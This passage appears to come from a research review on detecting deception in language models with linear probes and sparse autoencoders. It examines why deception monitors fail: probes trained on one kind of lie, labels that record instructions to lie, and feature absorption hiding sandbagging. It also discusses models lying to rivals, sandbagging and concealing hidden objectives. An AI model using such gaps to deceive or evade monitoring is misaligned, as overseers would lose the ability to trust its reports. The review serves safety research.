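In the experiment, the model plays a game in which its system prompt contains a secret, for example that an access flag is set to 1, and a user asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model replies with a letter whose meaning changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting the letter. The probes are truth probes, which predict the value of the flag, not whether the model is lying.

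With allies, the value of the flag and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on allies therefore cannot distinguish them, whichever of the two its label is supposed to represent. With rivals they are always opposite, and reversing the labels turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$. So on rival trials the same probe must satisfy

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}}=1 .$$

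Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it always lied to rivals. In the final layer, the probe trained on ally cases then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival cases, using the flag's true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation follows the answer the model should give, and the second follows the flag, but more weakly. With an ally, changing the flag from 0 to 1 moves the activation by (2, 1). With a rival, the change in the answer is reversed, so the same flag change moves the activation by (−2, 1). A difference-of-means probe trained on allies has weights (2, 1). With a rival, its score therefore changes by 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3 when it should go up. The weights (0,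 1) would work with both kinds of user, but the ally data don't favour them over (2, 1).

Testing the probe on more allies does not show whether it works on rivals. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two truth probes that were both perfectly accurate on allies they had not been trained on. On the same trials with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The comparison is limited because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally probe, including labelled trials with rivals. The prompt also states the secret, so the probe may just read a stored copy of it. In a variant where Gemma had to work out the secret by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe scored at chance up to layer 16 and 1.000 deeper in the network, which counts against simple copying. But no model that Jayabahu tested deceived reliably in that variant. Jayabahu also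 does not claim that the same ambiguity caused the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found. The result does show that a score below chance is not enough to conclude that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

### Is deception one direction or many?

Kumar claims to have decisively rejected the hypothesis that deception is a single direction. One supporting test restricted the probe to the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. The probe's AUROC on facts was 0.61 to 0.80, compared with more than 0.90 when it used five components.

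This test shows only that the first principal component fails to separate deceptive from honest examples, and another single direction could still separate them. Suppose two deceptive examples have activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and two honest ones have (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first principal component is the horizontal axis, which does not separate the two groups, but the vertical direction separates them perfectly. The direction of greatest variance may instead reflect the topic or the length of the reply. A full logistic probe also uses only one direction, since its score $w\cdot x+b$ depends only on the activation's component along $w$. Kumar's full probes scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on facts, so one direction was enough for that data set.

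Kumar also looks for structure in the differences between honest and deceptive activations, and finds no principal component larger than chance would produce. Kumar estimates the chance level by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. If each flip reverses a whole difference vector, and the analysis subtracts the mean as usual, this test was very unlikely to find a shared direction even if one existed. A direction common to all the differences appears in their mean, which the analysis subtracts from the real data. Random flips bring the mean close to zero, so subtracting it leaves the shared direction in the flipped data, where it adds to the variance. The flipped data will therefore almost always seem to have more structure than the real data.

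The transfer failures are better evidence. A probe that had found a direction common to all deception would have worked on all three data sets, and none did. But these failures do not prove that no such direction exists. In the example with allies and rivals, a probe trained on one group fails badly on the other, even though the weights (0, 1) work for both. Researchers may need to train a probe on several kinds of deception together to find a common direction.

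*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether truth probes transfer between domains. Its data covered five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and various kinds of lying, including sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on one domain often transferred poorly to another, but training on all domains together produced a probe that performed strongly across them. So a single direction can cover many domains that appear unrelated when each has its own probe.

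This alone does not show that the model has one feature for truth. If one kind of lie shifts activations by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), a probe with weights (1, 1) catches both, even though the two shifts are orthogonal. The researchers therefore also used methods that erase a concept from the activations. They found some directions that applied to truth in general, some that applied to one domain, and some that only certain domains shared. The domain-specific directions steered the model more effectively than the general ones.

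Natarajan and colleagues' results also fall between one direction and many. Their 16 specialised deception probes fell into four groups according to how similarly they scored the same replies. In the tightest group, which included the probes for evasion, forgery and white lies, the average correlation was 0.85. The probe for counterfeit evidence formed a group of its own. The components that Yoo and Skapars selected for different targets overlapped very little, and none appeared in all three selections. This low overlap is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, since a search that picks one component at a time may choose arbitrarily among several equally good ones.

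The evidence is consistent with a model representing several related properties, some broad and some narrow. An auditor looking for particular kinds of deception doesn't need to know how many of these properties the model represents. A direction that covers those kinds is enough, or a few directions if no single one covers them all.

### What do the labels record?

All these scores depend on the examples being labelled correctly. Kumar's facts data set counts an example as deceptive if the model was told to give a false answer. But 29% to 41% of these "deceptive" replies, depending on the size of the model, contained the correct answer anyway. For example, when told to answer falsely about which mammal builds a lodge, the 4B model began with "The North American beaver".

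Kumar scored successful and failed lies separately. The AUROC was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones in the 4B model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27B model. The probe's deception score was just as high when the model told the truth about beavers. Replies were sorted by matching text, which caused some errors. For example, "World War II" counted as a lie because the answer key said "WWII". But such errors can't easily explain why the two groups scored almost the same.

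The probe may detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but Kumar thinks the results fit better with a probe that recognises the instruction to lie. The difference matters to an auditor because a model with a hidden objective would not have a system prompt telling it to lie. The varied styles do not settle which it detects, since every style included the instruction to lie.

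Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on labels of the same sort. In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has been told to protect the company, even if this means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe trained on instructions for outright lies classifies it correctly. They suggest that the default probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

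Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two possible labels, "the model had an instruction to deceive" and "the model lied", agree. If half the examples have an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, the agreement is

$$\gamma=\tfrac12\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right],$$

where each $d$ is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% of the time under the deceptive one, so $\gamma$ was about 0.785. The other 21.5% of cases are the ones that can reveal which label a probe has learned to predict. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions every time, which makes $\gamma$ equal to 1 and leaves no such cases. A perfectly obedient model therefore makes a clean data set but a poor test.

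Strategic deception is even harder to label. Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers still lack the examples needed to evaluate a detector for it, and they use several existing data sets to show why. One is MASK, a benchmark whose scenarios pressure a model to contradict what it believes. In one scenario, a secret agent has to reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

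Five of the ten data sets that Natarajan and colleagues used come from MASK. If a model treats those scenarios as fiction, a probe that gives its replies low scores may be correct and still get a low AUROC. A high AUROC can be misleading too. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they changed the prompt to "Pretend you are Qwen", the difficulty disappeared. They think the first prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest. They based this test on the convincing game, the data set on which the default probe scored 0.984. Their result concerns a different model and different prompts, so it does not overturn that score, but a researcher would have to rule out a similar change in belief before calling the replies in that data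 set lies.

In another data set, the user asks for a single-letter answer and says that a correct one will help to build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. Because the model disclosed that its answer was false, it was hardly trying to deceive the user.

Written reasoning can provide better labels, because a model sometimes states that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models. But if every deceptive example contains such a statement, the test will not show whether the probe works on a model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning. Checking whether a behaviour depends on what the listener is likely to believe takes much more work than sorting replies by the preceding instruction.

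### Better examples or a canonical basis?

For the kinds of deception these researchers tested, the probes that failed needed better training examples. Natarajan and colleagues got nearly perfect separation on nine of their ten data sets once they trained the probe on examples from the same source, and Jayabahu got nearly perfect separation after adding rivals to the training data. Neither had to break the activations down into features, because a linear probe could already detect the signal.

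A canonical basis might still have helped to choose the right probe. An auditor with a list of well-understood features but no examples of the lie in question could discard a feature for the word "No" and keep one for withholding information. Yoo and Skapars offer some support for this. Their components were not canonical, but a language model's descriptions of them improved transfer without any labelled target data. One of the components that the ordinary role-play probe weighted most heavily was closely related to explicit denials, which may not appear in another setting.

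Their results also show that knowing which components are relevant is not enough. In another test, they ranked the components by how heavily a probe trained on labelled target data relied on them, then fitted a new probe on role-play data using only the highest-ranked ones. When the target was deliberate underperformance, this new probe did worse than chance. The components carried useful information about the target, but the probe learned the wrong way to combine them from the role-play data. An auditor with a canonical list of features would still need to work out how to combine them.

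The labelling problem would also remain. To find out whether a feature represents deceiving someone, rather than being told to lie or playing a character who lies, a researcher needs examples in which these occur separately. The same examples would improve a probe. They include models telling the truth despite instructions to lie, models lying without being told to, and obvious fiction, all in a variety of styles.

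Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and train probes for those, perhaps several at once. Each extra probe can add false alarms. Five probes that each flag 1% of honest cases could together flag up to 5%, so each would need a stricter threshold than a probe used alone.

Jayabahu points out that mixed training requires labelled cases of deception, and an auditor may have none from a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. The auditor can use other models or build model organisms, but then the probe has to transfer to the model under audit. None of these experiments tested that kind of transfer, and the auditor would have no confirmed lies from the audited model to check it against.

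## Have sparse autoencoders found a canonical set of features?

If someone could produce a canonical list of features, an auditor with no examples of a particular lie could use it to choose a probe. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main candidate for producing such a list. Leask and colleagues require the list to be complete, atomic and unique, and they devised tests for the first two properties. Other researchers have tested uniqueness by training the same SAE repeatedly.

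### Do SAEs leave features out?

Researchers choose an SAE's size, meaning its number of latents, before training it. If SAEs became complete at some size, larger ones would contain nothing new. To check this, Leask and colleagues "stitched" latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent, so stitching in a latent adds a term. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the sum now counts it twice.

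They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. Trying every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they compared latents' directions by cosine similarity. They classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar latent. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%.

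The exact count depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose after exploring the data (0.4 for Gemma 2 2B). But the error fell each time the SAE doubled in size, from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest. The improvements shrank but continued up to the largest SAE, so the researchers found no size at which the list of features was complete.

### Are the latents atomic?

When researchers enlarge an SAE, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In an early Anthropic study, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Splitting could mean that the larger SAE has separated a compound feature into its parts. But Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger SAEs that resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that the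 larger SAE had combined features.

The loss function explains why this happens. In the example of three colours and three shapes, suppose that each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, that all six are perpendicular, and that a blue square produces the sum of "blue" and "square". With six basic latents, the SAE reconstructs this exactly by using two latents at strength 1. With nine combined latents it needs only one, pointing halfway between "blue" and "square", at strength √2. Since neither SAE makes an error, only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, the two losses are

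$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{six}}=\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nine}}=\lambda\sqrt2\approx1.41\lambda .$$

The nine latents win for any positive $\lambda$, although they contain no additional information and none of them means "blue".

The combined latents do so much better because colour and shape always have the same strength. Suppose "blue" has strength 1 and "square" only 0.2. The combined latent can then do no better than 0.6 of each, with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while the six basic latents still make no error. Combined latents are therefore useful mainly when features occur together in fairly constant proportions.

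To see whether real latents were compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", which reconstructs the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

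The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein latent may be specific to Einstein. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses these parts to compute anything about Einstein. But an atomic latent should not have broken down into recognisable pieces.

### Would another team find the same latents?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a "seed". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in this seed, using the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one in another to maximize the average similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity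 of at least 0.7 in each.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a looser test on 96 SAEs, counting how often another run contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. Leask and colleagues had also compared decoder directions in SAEs of the same size.

| Study | Model | Latents | What had to match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
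| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | about 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | various | Decoder | 94% |

The matching rule only partly explains the wide range. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with larger dictionaries agree less with each other. They also found less agreement among TopK SAEs, a now common type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, than among older SAEs that penalise the sum of the latents' strengths. Earlier reports of more than 90% agreement came from small SAEs of the older type.

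Some of the latents without a partner were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. Its counterpart in the other SAE was active on single characters inside longer words. An auditor who had trained only the other SAE would probably have missed the country-name latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often, and many represented word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. The unstable latents' directions also spanned much the same region of activation space from run to run. Different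 SAEs seem to cover that region with different directions, which could happen if, for example, the model arranges a concept's values along a curve.

This is less reassuring for an auditor than for someone who wants to know what a model mostly does, because these measurements are averages over ordinary text. A latent that is active on one token in a million would hardly affect them, even if it were the only sign of a hidden objective.

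### When is there a unique answer?

Disagreement between runs could mean that there is no unique set of features, or that training fails to find it. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a unique answer exists, and *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that SAE researchers should make consistency a priority, reviews them. Suppose that at most $k$ features are active at once. The "spark" of a set of directions is the size of its smallest subset in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. If

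$$\text{spark}>2k,$$

no activation has two different explanations that use $k$ features or fewer.

In the example of five spokes in a plane, no two spokes lie on the same line, but any three are related in this way, so the spark is 3. If only one feature is active at a time, the explanation is unique because 3 is greater than 2 × 1. If two are active, uniqueness is no longer guaranteed because 3 is less than 2 × 2, which is why "1 and 3" could look the same as "2". For the directions themselves to be unique, apart from their order and length, the features must also occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

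Even then, training may miss the answer because it can get stuck in one of the loss's many local minima. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to this. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if runs disagree, they cannot all have recovered the true features. But agreement wouldn't show that they had, since the nine combinations of colour and shape could turn up in every run and still not be the basic features.

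### How much of this would random directions achieve?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The 100-dimensional activations contained 3,200 features in random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real text. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

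An auditor therefore can't infer how complete a dictionary is from how well it reconstructs activations. The artificial test was harder than real models in one respect, because it had one active feature for every five dimensions. The SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B had 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 7 to 29. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the artificial features when all were equally common, so the task was possible.

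The researchers had put in a definite list of features here, and most of the SAEs still missed nearly all of them, so failing to find a canonical basis doesn't prove that none exists.

In real models nobody knows the true features, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked how well SAEs could do on these tests when their learning was restricted. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest, and in another, they fixed the encoder weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

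The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, language models described their latents almost as accurately (0.88 compared with 0.90). The soft-frozen SAEs did as well or better on a test of editing one fact without disturbing others. If latents near random directions can pass these tests, passing them is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

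"Near random" needs qualification. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still turn by 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom in thousands of dimensions. It can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature that was almost perpendicular to it at the start. When the directions could not move at all, the share of variance captured by one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of another fell from about 0.73 to 0.6. So SAEs do learn something that random directions lack. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and explicitly say they are not a verdict against SAEs.

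### What is the list of features for?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that researchers proposed properties such as uniqueness and atomicity without first saying what the features were for. Their own answer is that features should serve as units in which people can explain a model's behaviour, which they call atomic interpretable units. From this they derive five requirements:

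- no two latents represent the same concept
- every concept has a latent
- each latent represents one concept
- no latent goes unused
- few latents are active on any one input

The requirements do not include uniqueness, and they apply to a set of concepts whose level of detail somebody has to choose. An SAE could therefore meet them all without being canonical in Leask and colleagues' sense.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and found that the most active latents had more near-duplicates and descriptions that predicted their activity slightly less well. They ranked latents by their average share of the total activity, then gave a language model a description of each latent and asked it to order three texts by how strongly the latent responded to them. The order was right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, though two of the seven designs did not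 clearly show this small gap. The top quarter also had 1.64 times the average number of connections to near-duplicates, meaning latents with similar decoder directions.

In one SAE, a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives such as "whose" had a decoder similarity of 0.74. The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they were active together on only 7. Adding either latent's decoder direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the same next word. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding, meaning that one direction of influence is divided among latents that respond to different contexts. If an SAE split deception this way, an auditor who monitored only one of the latents would miss some of it.

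### Could a larger or better SAE succeed?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that much of the apparent instability would be expected if atomic features existed. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can represent every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and that any smaller exact dictionary needs at least $2K$ active features on some inputs.

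The colours and shapes break the second assumption, because nothing is both blue and red. The assumption also fails when a specific feature, such as lying about refunds, is never active without a general one, such as lying. Peng and colleagues show that the directions are then not unique, because part of the general feature's direction can be moved into the specific feature's direction. Under further conditions, a large enough SAE should still identify when each feature is active.

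Their theory predicts that larger SAEs recover more features, starting with the most common. They tested this using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

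Some features that split as SAEs grew also reappeared whole in even larger SAEs. In an SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for inputs beginning with "a" caught 96% of those beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% with 2,048 latents but was 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more latents per text, so splitting may largely result from setting the sparsity too strictly.

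These results conflict with the disagreement between seeds less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues mostly followed the latents of a small SAE into larger ones, while Paulo and Belrose measured agreement across a whole dictionary. If common features are stable and rare ones are not, a larger dictionary will keep the stable features and add many unstable ones, so the percentage of features that match across seeds will fall.

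The theory is less reassuring about rare features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls in proportion to $i^{-1.5}$, the number of features that an SAE with $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover grows only as $m^{1/3}$, so doubling that number requires eight times as many latents. SAEs did much better than this guarantee in simulations, but they still recover common features first, and a hidden objective that rarely becomes active would be among the last. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on a language model's activations.

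Others have changed the method. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one quick step. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces that step with a separate search for the best sparse explanation of each activation, and reports better agreement between seeds on several language and vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs and built new SAEs from those that recurred most often. The new SAEs were more stable and almost as accurate. Both methods address uniqueness, but neither ensures that the latents shared across runs are atomic.

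A more radical proposal is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations, writing them as a sum of simple mechanisms, only a few of which are needed for any one input. These mechanisms would be closer to what the network computes than an SAE's latents, which also reflect the text the SAE was trained on. But a preference for using few parts can favour compounds here too, so researchers would have to test the mechanisms for uniqueness and atomicity, as they have tested latents.

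### Useful without being canonical

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task. When they used single latents to detect known properties of texts, the best size varied across data sets. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE as one useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

That is often enough for an open-ended audit. The auditor can train several SAEs with different sizes and seeds and look through all of them for hypotheses. A latent that leads the auditor to the right hypothesis is useful even if no other run reproduces it, because the auditor can then test that hypothesis against the model's behaviour.

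The features an SAE finds are not enough to rule out deception. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of 32,768 latents each, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in the other eight. A tenth SAE would presumably have added about 11,000 latents not found in the first nine.

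## Can a feature labelled "deception" miss deception?

An auditor might find a latent that activates on many lies and use it to detect deception. The latent may still miss a whole class of lies, because SAE training favors keeping a general latent inactive when a more specific one is active. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this failure feature absorption and studies it in spelling, where the right answer is undisputed.

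### A latent that skips "short"

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word. They looked in SAEs for the latent most similar to each probe. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the match for S was latent 6510. It activates on most words that begin with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly.

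Latent 1085 is active there instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, so anyone reading its examples would label it as the word "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

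To check that the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct letter over the others. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 weakened this preference by far the most. They then removed only the part of the latent's direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the test. Zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the earlier drop had come from the S information in it.

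The researchers counted such cases by looking for words the probe got right while all the letter's main latents were inactive. They recorded absorption if one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the spelling. This rule misses cases where several latents share the effect or where the main latent is weakly active, so the counts are probably too low. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they had trained on small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time.

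### Why training rewards the gap

Absorption comes from the same sparsity penalty that favours a "blue square" latent over separate latents for colour and shape. It arises when one feature (the child) never occurs without another (the parent), as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues built a toy case in which the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular.

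| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | Parent | Parent |
| Parent and child | 5% | Parent and child | Child |
| Neither | 75% | None | None |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, because with absorption the child latent's direction is the sum of the parent and child feature directions. The sparsity penalty favours absorption, which activates fewer latents.

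There is also a continuous path from one solution to the other. Let $p$ and $c$ be the parent and child directions, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent's activity is $(p-\delta c)\cdot x$ when that is positive, and the child latent's direction is $c+\delta p$. When both features are present, the parent latent has activity $1-\delta$ and the child latent has activity 1, so the reconstruction is

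$$(1-\delta)\,p+(c+\delta p)=p+c,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The average activity that the penalty applies to is

$$0.20\times1+0.05\times(2-\delta)=0.30-0.05\,\delta .$$

Every increase in $\delta$ lowers the loss, so training pushes towards full absorption. Chanin and colleagues saw this when they trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the parent latent stopped responding to inputs where both occurred.

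The parent latent is then active on 20% of inputs when it should be active on 25%, so its recall is 80% overall but zero on the child's cases.

If the parent's strength varies, the parent latent can still respond weakly when the child is present. In another toy experiment, the latent had an activity of 1.00 when the parent appeared alone at full strength. With the child also present, its activity was 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1.00, 0.12 when it was 0.90 and zero when it was 0.75. An auditor who flagged only activity of 0.50 or more would miss all three cases.

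### The same gap in a latent for deceiving

In a hypothetical version with deception, a model has a feature for deceiving, which is present on 1,000 of every million tokens, and a feature for deliberately failing a capability test, which is present only on 10 of those 1,000. Separate latents for the two features would be active 1,010 times per million tokens. Absorption would reduce this to 1,000, because the "deceiving" latent would be inactive on the 10 test-failure tokens. That latent would still have a recall of 99%, so an auditor who checked it on a random sample of the model's lies would think it excellent, even though it would miss every deliberate test failure.

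The latent that did respond might be labelled something like "exam questions", since the text it responds to would be full of them. That label would give the auditor no reason to look for deception.

Nobody has shown that a real model has this pair of features or that an SAE has merged them. The hypothetical also requires the child to have its own latent, which very rare concepts often lack. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept only if the concept's frequency in text was at least about one divided by the number of latents in use. A kind of deceit much rarer than that would probably have no latent to take over from the general one. The danger is greatest for a kind that is common enough in the SAE's training text to get its own latent, but so rare among the model's lies that a random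 sample contains few examples.

The toy dictionary also suggests that a complete list of features may not be enough to rule out deception. The dictionary is complete, since it reconstructs every input exactly, but the parent's latent is inactive in a fifth of the cases where the parent feature is present. This happens because the dictionary isn't atomic: the child's latent contains two features. An auditor who checked only the latent labelled "deceiving" could therefore wrongly conclude that deception was absent.

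### What absorption leaves intact

An SAE that only reads activations doesn't change them, so a probe can still use the information in them. In the toy case, suppose a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on inputs with the parent alone and inputs with neither feature. The probe's weights are $p$, and its score on an input with both features is $p\cdot(p+c)=1$, the same as for the parent alone. So it detects the child's cases even though it wasn't trained on any. Real probes often transfer less well, because kinds of deception differ in more ways than they do in this example.

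In the spelling experiments, no SAE's first-letter latents performed as well as the supervised probes. SAEs with few active latents tended to have letter latents that were usually right when active but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, the letter latents missed fewer words but more often activated on words starting with other letters.

Reading several latents together also recovers the missing information. In the toy case, the activities of the parent and child latents add up to 1 whenever the parent is present. This fits Moustafa and colleagues' finding that, for lies, probes on all the latents did about as well as probes on the raw activations.

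It is hard to know which latents to combine. Chanin and colleagues used labelled words to choose up to 15 latents per letter and trained a probe on them. This helps when a concept has split in an obvious way, such as when one latent responds to a capital L and another to a small one. But it did not eliminate absorption, which they counted only where all of a letter's split latents were inactive. To use this method for deception, an auditor would need labelled examples of the rare kind. Without them, the method would be unlikely to select the latent for that kind.

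Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for gaps without labels by comparing a latent's encoder and decoder. In the toy case with full absorption, the encoder weights that determine the parent latent's activity are $p-c$, while its decoder direction is $p$. Such a mismatch could indicate an absorbed feature, though they caution that it may have other causes. Their measure of absorption requires a probe that already detects the concept, and an auditor with a reliable probe for deception needs the latent much less.

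### How much do better SAEs help?

The most thoroughly tested remedy is a change to the training objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside each other like Russian dolls. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own. So must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, training minimises

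$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

where the last term revives unused latents and a separate rule limits how many latents are active.

The toy case shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the small dictionary contains only the parent latent and the large one contains both. Without absorption, the small dictionary misses only $c$ on the child's inputs. The squared error is 1 on these inputs, which are 5% of the total, so the average is 0.05. With absorption, the parent latent is inactive on these inputs and the small dictionary misses $p+c$. The squared error there is then 2, which raises the average reconstruction loss by 0.05, to 0.10. If training also applies a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ times the total activity, counted once, absorption reduces the penalty by $0.05\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is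 greater than 1. Chanin and colleagues' toy SAE used a $\lambda$ of 0.00003.

Bussmann and colleagues used the first-letter test to compare SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token. They measured the absorption rate, which is roughly the share of correctly classified words on which another latent had taken over. It was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary design called BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE also needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it captured 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

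Absorption also appeared in a small model trained on children's stories, in a case unrelated to spelling. An SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still responded to the name.

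*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, using a version of the test that can also detect partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Allowing more active latents reduced it. Auditors therefore face a trade-off, because larger dictionaries are more likely to include a rare concept but, in most designs, are also more prone to absorption.

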